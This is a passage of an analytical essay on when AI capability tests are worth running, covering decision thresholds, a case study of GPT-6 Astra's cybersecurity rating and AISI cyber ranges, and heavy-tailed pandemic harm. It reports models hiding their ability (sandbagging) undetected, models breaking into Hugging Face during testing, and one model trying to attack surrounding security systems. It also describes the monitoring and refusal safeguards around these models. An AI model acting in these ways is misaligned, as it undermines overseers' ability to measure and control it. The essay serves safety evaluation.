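| Prior mean | Distance in true widths | True value of a perfect test | Value the developer calculates | Understated by a factor of |
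|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | $1,197,000 | $598,000 | 2 |
| 47 | 1 | $250,000 | $12,700 | 20 |
| 44 | 2 | $25,500 | $11 | 2,400 |
| 41 | 3 | $1,150 | less than 1 cent | 5 million |

Halving the width of the prior halves the typical size of a mistake, which explains the factor of 2 at the threshold. Away from the threshold, it also doubles the distance to the threshold, measured in widths. At 44 points, the developer thinks the threshold is four widths away when it is two, and very little of the bell curve lies that far out.

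The error is largest in dollars at the threshold, but it rarely matters there, because a $10,000 test is worth running whether its value is $598,000 or $1,197,000. At 44 points, the same error makes the developer skip a test worth two and a half times its price. The rule of testing near the threshold is therefore least reliable when following it means not testing.

If the prior is too wide, the developer instead pays $10,000 for a test worth $11. That mistake costs at most the price of the test, while the loss from a prior that is too narrow grows with the stakes. At $80 million per point, the figure used earlier for biology, the developer at 44 points would still calculate a value below $1,000 and skip a test worth about $2 million. When a missed danger would be very harmful and testing is fairly cheap, it is safer to assume a prior that is too wide than one that is too narrow.

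Past errors can help correct both faults. If a developer's estimates have usually been too low by about the same amount, the developer should raise the next one. If they have missed in both directions, the developer should increase the width to account for the misses. For example, suppose a developer believes the width is 1.5 points, but its past estimates have typically been off-centre by 2.6 points in no predictable direction. It should use a width of $\sqrt{1.5^2+2.6^2}$, or about 3 points.

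Given the forecasting record, raising forecasts of benchmark scores seems sensible. For forecasts of how much AI helps a novice, widening the ranges is the better correction, because raising the forecasts would have made the laboratory predictions worse.

### Testing to check the prior

A test far from the threshold can also check the beliefs used to decide where all the other tests go. A developer will see value in this check only if they allow that the width of the prior may be wrong, in which case they can calculate that value.

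Suppose the developer expects to release a series of models with prior means of 44 points. The developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the right width is 1.5 points and a 20 percent chance that it is 3. A perfect test costs $10,000. For one model, the test is worth 20 percent of $25,500, or about $5,100, so the developer would normally skip it.

If the developer runs the test anyway, the true score will be more than 3 points from the estimate about 5 percent of the time if the narrow prior is right, and 32 percent of the time if the wide prior is right. A gap that large raises the chance that the wide prior is right from 20 to 64 percent. Testing each later model is then worth about $16,200, more than it costs, so the developer should test them all. If the gap is smaller, the developer can go back to skipping them.

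The check loses $4,900 on the first model. It gains an average of about $620 on each later model, because it has a 10 percent chance of changing how the developer treats those models. It therefore pays for itself if there are at least eight later models. The true gain is slightly larger, because the exact size of the error is better evidence than whether it exceeded 3 points, and the developer could go back to not testing if the surprises stopped.

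A check is worth more when many decisions rest on the same beliefs. The virology comparison was a good check because the experts had also predicted when AI would gain other capabilities in the survey, mostly between 2030 and 2040, and an error of more than five years on one prediction was a reason to distrust the rest. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained another of those capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about making biological threats.

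The objection to such checks is that testers are scarce, and a week spent far from the threshold could go to a decision that is still open. This is right at the stakes just described. One week of cybersecurity testing in the earlier four-week plan was worth $564,000, and a check that took that week would be a bad use of time however many models followed. At $80 million per point, which represents the kind of biological harm that worries people most, the check would be worth about $408,000 on the first model and would gain about $73,000 on each later one, even if every further test also took a week from cybersecurity. Three later models would then be enough to justify it.

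Developers can also do many checks using tests they would run anyway. A model near the threshold is worth testing under either width, so the developer only has to write down its estimate and range beforehand and compare them with the result. If results keep falling outside the range, the range is too narrow. Separate checks are needed mainly where this record is uninformative. For example, a developer's success in predicting hacking scores is poor evidence about its predictions for laboratory work.

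### When only a range of priors can be defended

The 20 percent chance of a wider prior was invented, and a real developer might have no good way to choose one. Estimates of AI risk differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts its experts' 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with the 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades that it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It may be more honest to work with the set of all priors that the evidence does not rule out.

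Often every prior in the set leads to the same decision. If the mean could be anywhere from 49 to 51 points and the width anywhere from 1.5 to 3, a perfect test is worth at least $227,000 under every prior, so the developer should clearly run it if it costs $10,000. If the mean could be anywhere from 44 to 47, the test's value ranges from $11 to $250,000. The test is then worth running under some priors but not others, so the developer needs another rule to decide.

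One candidate is gamma-maximin, where "gamma" is the set of priors. The decision-maker finds each action's expected outcome under the prior in the set that is least favorable to it, and chooses the action whose worst-case expected outcome is best. Suppose the mean is 44 and only the width is in doubt. Leaving the safeguard off without testing loses $25,500 on average under the widest prior, while a perfect test limits the loss to the test's price. Under this rule, the developer would therefore pay up to $25,500 for a perfect test, the same as if the width were known to be 3.

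This protects against a prior that is too narrow, but the most extreme prior in the set alone determines how much the developer would pay for the test. If the developer also included a width of 6 points, it would pay up to $500,000 for the same test. A developer who cannot justify a single width may find it just as hard to justify the limits of a range.

Oddly, someone who follows this rule may refuse a free test. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and leaving a dangerous model unprotected loses 10, so the decision threshold is a 10 percent chance of danger. If good evidence puts the chance at 8 percent, the developer leaves the safeguard off, because that loses only 0.8 units on average.

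Now suppose the developer can run a free test that returns a high or a low score. Half of harmless models score high. Dangerous models either all score high, because they show what they can do, or all score low, because they hide it. The developer cannot justify assigning any particular probability to either possibility.

If the score is high, the worst case is that dangerous models show their ability. If the score is low, the worst case is that they hide it. Either way, the chance of danger is then 0.08/0.54, or about 15 percent, and the developer adds the safeguard. Taking the test thus leads to a certain loss of 1 unit, compared with 0.8 without it, so the developer declines the test.

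A defender of the rule can say that the developer refuses the test because it foresees that the test would push it into a choice it now considers worse. Fear of bad news is not the reason, since the developer does not know what either score would mean. If it could commit in advance to ignoring the score, it would have no reason to refuse.

A Bayesian replies that the developer should assign a probability to dangerous models hiding their ability, because free information then cannot have a negative value. If that probability is 50 percent, the chance of danger is 8 percent after either score, so the test is worth nothing. If it is 10 percent, only a high score justifies the safeguard, and the test is worth 0.19 units.

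Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, turned this into a general argument. Expected-utility theory includes an independence condition, under which a preference between two gambles stays the same when each is mixed in the same way with a third. Wakker showed that anyone who violates this condition will sometimes decline free information. He worked with known probabilities but noted that the argument also applies to unknown ones, where the sure-thing principle takes the place of independence. The developer in the example violates that principle because it would add the safeguard after either score but prefers to leave it off before seeing the score.

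One objection is that Wakker assumes people will always agree in advance with their own later choices, which is close to assuming independence itself. He answers that he needs only the weaker premise that a person chooses what she prefers when the time comes, can foresee this, and cannot commit in advance to a different choice. He concedes that the argument may still look circular, because a defender of independence can always explain a refusal by saying that the information changed something else. He therefore suggests that readers may take the argument as a proposal about what a decision theory should satisfy.

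The Bayesian reply is persuasive about the refusal, because a rule that leads someone to turn down a free and harmless test is hard to trust. It helps the developer less, who still has no grounds for choosing 10 percent over 50 percent, and that choice determines whether the test has any value.

In this example, the developer can do better by finding out whether dangerous models hide their ability. It can then read the score correctly and add the safeguard only after the score that dangerous models produce. That happens 54 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.54 units. This loss is the same whichever explanation is true, so a Bayesian with any prior in the set and a follower of the worst-case rule would both gain from combining this study with the test. The combination is worth up to 0.26 units to the follower of the worst-case rule, who would refuse the test by itself.

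## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it placed below its Critical level for cybersecurity. By September it had placed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level. In November a British government institute tested that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rating was hardly in doubt by then. The value of the information from a test of hacking ability was very different each time.

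### The two levels

Both levels concern exploits, which are methods of using a software flaw to break into a system. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. According to Particle News's summary of OpenAI's warning about its coming models, a model at the High level could enable working zero-day exploits or assist stealthy intrusions into company networks. Scores on OpenAI's internal hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November.

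OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find flaws and build zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. Critical therefore requires more independence than High, and better-defended targets. The wording leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a hardened system must be.

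In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. Outside testers found little reason to rate it higher. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that measures AI models' hacking ability, reports low success rates against real products. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had already found the most severe of the flaws.

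### The evidence on Astra

On August 7, after expert assessments and a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model, Astra. The company concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold and released it two days later.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The seven hardest of these, called "Elite" | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
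| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws that a model must turn into exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have met some of these flaws in its training data. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that to break in. OpenAI then built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's score on recent flaws at 39 percent, so a stronger model could still score higher on them, which is impossible on the older set.

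The most direct evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours.

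Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These seven failures are weak evidence against the Critical rating, because a Critical model that solved each Elite challenge 20 percent of the time would still fail all seven about one time in five. A verified break-in is much stronger evidence of the ability, because a model without it would be unlikely to succeed.

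However, the first condition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI described only two of these expert-led targets, so a strict reader could have waited for more. By September, waiting would have made little practical difference, because OpenAI had added protections before it was sure they were needed, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

### Which pause came from the test

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons.

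| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Reason | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain training, including some for Astra | A break-in at Hugging Face | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
| Internal work with Astra that lacked the new controls | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Once the work met the controls |
| A large training run for future versions | Stricter requirements for training environments | August 28 |
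| Parts of Astra's release | Protections against misuse and unauthorized actions | September 3 |

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI was delaying Astra's release after the model "reached critical hacking abilities". In its announcement three days earlier, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule those abilities out. The company later confirmed that it had delayed parts of both development and release, and it had begun doing so before it was sure the model had reached that level.

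An incident that did not involve Astra caused the two-week pause, so the pause should not count toward the value of the capability test. Other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on a hacking benchmark with their refusals reduced.

The incident also shows that a realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself do damage, which the earlier examples left out. A developer should subtract the expected damage from the test's value. The problem is worst for strong models, whose tests are otherwise the most informative. Isolating the test reduces the expected damage but may make the result less realistic.

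### What the rating changed

Because the Critical level calls for safeguards during development too, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them and isolated its testing environments. It also required the model to pass behavioral tests before employees could use it, and limited their use at first. Automated monitors check the model's actions and written reasoning, and alert people who can stop the work.

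OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company extended this monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and that this takes a significant amount of computing power. The monitoring also delays some customers. When the monitor flags a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review it before it continues. In software built on the model, a flagged task stops.

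The most visible change was in access to the model's hacking abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model was limited at launch to defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, and blocked from creating exploits. OpenAI first gave advanced access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, part of its program for vetted defenders.

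These measures become worthwhile at different probabilities of danger. Encrypting a model doesn't burden customers, so it is worth doing even when the probability is low, while blocking legitimate security work is justified only at a higher probability. A test result may therefore justify encryption even if it is too weak to justify blocking that work.

### The simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack without help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for models to find.

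| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no internet access. It told them to gain administrator control over one part of the network, but gave them no login details or method. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

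*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

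A more important problem was a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. If all three models had this extra access, it does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the others succeeded. But it weakens the result as evidence for the second Critical condition, which requires a complete attack, because the models could skip part of the work of getting in. AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's rating, and it plans to test the two starting points separately.

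### What a score of zero leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol's zero might suggest that it was far from the Critical level, but the result is compatible with a fairly high chance of success. If a model succeeds with probability $q$ in each independent run, it fails ten times in a row with probability $(1-q)^{10}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. AISI used ten attempts on its earlier ranges. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a new version of Anthropic's model also succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on an industrial range that no model had solved before.

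More runs would reduce the uncertainty about the success rate, and 100 failures would bring the limit down to 3 percent. But a model with a low success rate may still be close to succeeding, for example when an attack has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing a run | Chance of failing all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | one in a million | nearly 100% |
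| 80% | 1% | 89% |
| 90% | 12% | 27% |
| 95% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 82% | nearly 0% |

A model with a 50 percent chance of completing each step and one with an 80 percent chance will both usually score zero, even though the second is much closer to success. A model that improves from 90 to 99 percent per step goes from succeeding occasionally to succeeding dependably. The final score can therefore jump between two generations even when the models' skills at individual steps have improved steadily.

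Scores of zero have other explanations too. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without being detected, so a low score from a later model would be harder to trust.

A developer can learn more from a failed run by counting the steps the model completed. ExploitBench tracks 16 stages of progress, whereas ExploitGym, another of OpenAI's tests, gives no credit for a partial exploit. Tasks of mixed difficulty also help. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15 percent of the attacks on real products and 6 of the 10 long scenarios in Irregular's tests. Those scores revealed more about the model's ability than a zero on Zero Energy could have, because a stronger model could score higher and a weaker one lower.

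### The same test at three moments

An example with invented numbers shows how the value of testing changed. Suppose that applying the Critical safeguards loses 1 unit of value, and releasing a Critical model without them loses 20 units. The safeguards prevent the 20-unit loss, so the decision threshold is a 5 percent chance that the model is Critical. The available test flags 90 percent of Critical models and clears 95 percent of the others.

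| Moment | Chance that the model is Critical | Value of a perfect test | Value of the available test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 1% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Astra, before the August tests | 10% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Astra, after the first results | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 99% | 0.01 | 0 |

The July test has some value because a flag would raise the chance from 1 to 15 percent and lead the developer to add the safeguards. Just before the August tests, the developer would add them by default, but a clearance would lower the chance to about 1 percent and make them unnecessary. The first results raise the chance to 50 percent. A clearance from the same test would then still leave a 10 percent chance, even if its errors were independent, so the safeguards would stay on.

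By November no plausible test result could change the decision, because even a clearance would lower the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the Critical level only from 99 to 91 percent. More tests of the same kind would not have helped much either, since its predecessor had already broken into hardened software.

The better month to test, July or August, depends on the stakes. If an unprotected Critical model caused a loss of 200 units instead of 20, the decision threshold would be 0.5 percent. The available test would be worth 0.74 units in July and nothing just before the August tests, because a clearance in August could no longer justify leaving the safeguards off. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, which suggests that OpenAI put the chance of Critical ability below its own threshold. An overconfident developer might do the same, and would also undervalue the July test.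 With either loss, the November test is worth almost nothing for this decision.

### What the November tests could still decide

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model soon afterward and rated it Critical. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so even an extraordinary score could not have raised the model's rating. A developer could still delay a release after such a score, but no written rule would require it.

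It was less clear whether the safeguards were adequate. AISI ran its test with them off, so its result showed only what an attacker might gain by getting past them. Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's collection of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would get past the refusals 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has classifiers and account checks behind the refusals, so this calculation does not estimate the whole system's failure rate. Testing all the layers together would provide that estimate.

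A test of the safeguards can be valuable when another capability test is not. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the safeguards have a serious gap. Leaving the gap in place would mean a loss of 20 units, while another round of repairs would close it at a loss of 1 unit. The developer should make the repairs unless a test shows that they are unnecessary. A perfect test of the safeguards is therefore worth 0.85 units, compared with 0.01 for a perfect test of whether GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical.

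A version of the zero problem also arises in safeguard tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A failure too rare to appear in a test can still be likely to happen at least once in millions of uses.

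AISI's figures could also inform safeguards that OpenAI can adjust incrementally. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half the time and money. More people can afford cheaper attacks, so OpenAI might vet more users or review long-running tasks sooner, even though the rating stays the same. The more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra is available only to a smaller group of approved security users, and OpenAI could expand or shrink that group as evidence comes in.

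Anyone proposing a new threshold would first have to say what action it should trigger. One candidate threshold is the ability to remain undetected on a network with active defenders, which might call for withholding the model altogether. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so a perfect score on it provides little evidence about this ability. A range with a security team would cost more but would be more likely to change a decision.

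The existing range may still be useful for the models AISI plans to test from other developers, because their results are harder to predict. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organisations that run computer networks to reassess their defences. A company that had expected several more years before AI could attack a hardened network might now pay for protections it had put off, even though the result had almost no bearing on OpenAI's rating.

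## Pandemics and other harms with no typical size

In the Astra example, the better month to test depended on whether an unprotected Critical model would cause a loss of 20 units or 200. For a biological weapon, nobody can estimate the loss even roughly. Past epidemics have each killed between a few thousand and more than a hundred million people, and a handful of them caused most of the deaths. The decision threshold depends on the average harm, and events too rare to appear in any record may account for most of that average.

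### How a power law works

Adult heights have a typical size, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. Harm that follows a power law has no typical size. Each time the size doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls by the same factor. If the smallest harm is $m$, then

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. A lower exponent makes extreme harms more common. Doubling the size cuts the chance to a quarter if the exponent is 2, to a half if it is 1, and only to about 62 percent if it is 0.7.

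We can sort harms into bands of 10 to 20 units, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and so on to see how the exponent affects the average. With an exponent of 2, each band is a quarter as likely as the one before and its harms are twice as large, so it adds half as much to the average, and the total converges to 20. With an exponent of 1, each band is half as likely and twice as harmful, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Below 1, each band adds more than the one before. The average is therefore $m\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ if the exponent is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

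Ordinary growth can produce such a tail. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) points out that the death toll of a pandemic can lack a finite average even though its growth rate is well behaved. If an outbreak always has a 60 percent chance of doubling once more before it ends, its final size follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.74.

### The record of past epidemics

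*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death toll estimates for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone caused nearly two-fifths of all the deaths.

They fitted a power-law tail to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the list, and their result corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6. The exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20 percent, and their conclusion also held when they dropped up to seven epidemics at random.

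Those checks do not remove the uncertainty from having only about 25 large epidemics. The standard error gives the exponent a rough 95 percent range of 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values that imply a finite average. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could point to a finite average, but they would still not trust the average of such an erratic sample. No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite anyway. Allowing for this limit, they estimated an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic.

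Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution could explain the same data equally well. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the average is always finite. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics. The fitted exponent also rose as Corral left out more of the smaller epidemics, as one would expect if the data were log-normal.

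This dispute matters less for decisions than it seems to, because a finite average can depend on unseen events almost as heavily as an infinite one. Corral's fitted curve implies an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than were alive in 2020. Capping the toll at the world's population lowers the average to about 14 million, which is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure.

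In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. They studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them, and estimated an exponent of 0.71. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed the course of many diseases, so their exponent describes a world without much modern medicine.

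The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so the researchers estimated frequency separately from intensity. At the rate of new outbreaks around 1918, an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu would occur once every 91 years on average. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, it would occur once every 400 years, or once every 127 years if environmental change tripled that rate.

In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated that one would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. This goes far beyond the data, because a pandemic that killed half the world's population in a year would be almost 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu, the most extreme event on record. If a Spanish flu comes once every 400 years, an exponent of 0.71 implies such a pandemic about once every 10,000 years,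 an exponent of 1.1 about once every 55,000 years, and an exponent of 2 about once every 3 million years.

All these figures describe natural disease. An attacker could choose a pathogen that spreads well, or could fail in ways that have no natural equivalent, so the exponent for AI-assisted attacks might be lower or higher.

### How the exponent moves the decision threshold

The doctor's two-state problem, applied to a model that is either dangerous or harmless, shows how much this number matters. A safeguard costs 1 unit and prevents all the harm. Without it, a dangerous model causes at least 10 units of harm, and larger harms follow a power law. The decision threshold is 1 divided by the average harm from a dangerous model. The last two columns give the value of a test to a developer who thinks the model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. The test with errors has a sensitivity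 of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| Tail exponent | Average harm | Decision threshold | Value of a perfect test | Value of the test with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 3.3% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 0.9% | 0.99 | 0.67 |

With an exponent of 2, the developer's belief is well below the threshold, so the developer leaves the safeguard off and has little use for a test. With an exponent of 1.1, the same belief is almost exactly at the threshold, and a perfect test is close to its maximum value, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the model.

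Data are unlikely to show which row applies. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. An estimate of 1.5 from 25 events has a standard error of 0.3, so exponents from 0.9 to 2.1 are plausible. This uncertainty adds to any doubt about the model's capability.

### When the average depends on a cap

If the exponent is 1 or less, the average harm is infinite and any chance of danger above zero justifies the safeguard. To get a usable threshold, the developer has to cap the harm. Counting every harm above $H$ as equal to $H$ gives an average of

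$$m\left[1+\frac{(H/m)^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

for any exponent other than 1. The table shows the resulting decision thresholds, with the smallest harm still at 10 units.

| Tail exponent | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 100,000 | Cap of 10 million | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.1 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% | none above zero |
| 0.7 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.05% | none above zero |

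The cap makes no visible difference when the exponent is 2. When the exponent is 0.7, close to Marani and colleagues' estimate, raising the cap from 1,000 units to 10 million cuts the threshold by a factor of 19. An exponent of 1.1 gives a finite average, but even a cap of 10 million leaves out nearly a quarter of that average.

World population is an obvious cap if only deaths count. If 10 units stand for 1,000 deaths, 8 billion deaths are 80 million units, and an exponent of 0.7 puts the threshold at about 0.03 percent. But the cap would be much higher for someone who thinks that human extinction would be far worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent all future lives.

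### Why a test does not become infinitely valuable

If the safeguard works and the average harm is large, a test for such harms is worth at most 1 unit. The developer adds the safeguard by default and loses 1 unit by doing so. A test can only help by showing that the safeguard is unnecessary, which would save that unit.

If the harm is fixed at 1,000 units, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and the test with errors is worth running only if the chance of danger is between about 0.01 and 0.45 percent. In the doctor's example, where the harm was 10 units, the range was 1.4 to 33 percent.

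As in the doctor's example, missed cases mainly set the upper limit, and here each one causes 1,000 units of harm. Out of 100,000 models that each have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the test clears 89,100 harmless ones, which saves 89,100 units of safeguards. It also clears 200 dangerous ones, which cause 200,000 units of harm. A developer who acted on these results would do much worse than one who protected every model without testing.

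Removing the false alarms would not make this test useful. It would clear all 99,000 harmless models, but the harm from the 200 dangerous models it missed would still be twice the benefit of clearing the harmless ones. To be useful, the test needs a sensitivity above 91 percent when the chance of danger is 1 percent, and above 99 percent when the chance is 10 percent. If the average harm is infinite, a test that never misses a dangerous model is still worth almost 1 unit, but a test that misses even a tiny fraction of them is worth nothing.

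### Safeguards that only partly work

Suppose the safeguard prevents 90 percent of the harm, rather than all of it as assumed so far. A dangerous model that would have caused 1,000 units of harm then still causes 100. The threshold for adding the safeguard rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, but the developer now has a reason to consider withholding the model.

If withholding it prevents all the harm and gives up 20 units of benefit, the developer should withhold it when the chance of danger is above 19 percent. At that point a perfect test is worth 16.2 units and the test with errors is worth 10.8. Imperfect tests become useful again because the safeguard limits the damage when they miss a danger. No test can now be worth more than 20 units, the benefit lost by withholding.

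The threshold also depends on which harms the safeguard stops. Suppose the exponent is 0.7 and the safeguard stops every harm up to 1,000 units and none above. Larger harms occur with or without it, so they don't affect the choice. The harm it prevents averages about 70 units, which puts the threshold at 1.4 percent with no need for a cap. A classifier that stops novices but not skilled teams might work this way, if skilled teams would cause the worst attacks. A safeguard that reduced every harm by the same percentage would leave the developer with the original problem.

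### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails are hard to avoid when people must learn about a catastrophe from limited data. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he first assumes that future economic growth follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's width, the probability of larger losses would fall fast enough to keep the expected loss finite. But they have to estimate the width from past observations, so someone who begins without firm views should instead use a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a power-law tail.

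Weitzman combines this tail with the assumption that an extra unit of consumption matters more to people the poorer they are. He then asks how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. For worse and worse disasters, the importance of that unit grows faster than the probability falls, so the answer is infinite. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number of them changes this result.

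To get a finite answer, he sets a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Under his "dismal theorem," the answer grows without limit as that payment rate rises, however much data people have. In one of his examples, with a payment rate of 1,000 times consumption, society would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. At 100 times, roughly the figure economists use for an individual life, the same formula gives 33 percent.

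Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how little we can infer about a distribution's tail from its middle. He starts with two estimates of warming if carbon dioxide doubled, a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, and fits both a power law and a bell curve to them. The chance of at least 10°C is 1.4 percent under the power law and less than one in a million under the bell curve.

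The theorem implies that a developer needs more evidence to justify leaving the safeguard off as the cap rises. Suppose the exponent is 0.7 and the chance of danger is 1 percent. With a cap of 1,000 units, one clearance from the test with errors is enough. A cap of 100,000 requires two independent clearances, and a cap of 10 million requires three. Enough clearances can justify leaving the safeguard off under any given cap, but a high enough cap makes any fixed number of them insufficient. Extreme harm therefore weakens the case for testing, because it lowers the threshold further below the developer's belief.

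Weitzman recommends spending less research effort on the likeliest outcomes and more on the worst ones. The example partly supports this. Suppose the developer thinks exponents of 2 and 0.7 are equally likely, with a cap of 10 million units and a 1 percent chance of danger. The average harm is then about 1,050 units, so the developer adds the safeguard, and the test with errors is worth nothing. Learning the exponent is worth 0.4 units, because there is a 50 percent chance that it is 2, in which case the developer could leave the safeguard off. But Weitzman's own argument implies that data alone will not reveal the exponent. The developer would need other knowledge, such as biological limits on how fast a disease can spread and kill.

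### Nordhaus's reply

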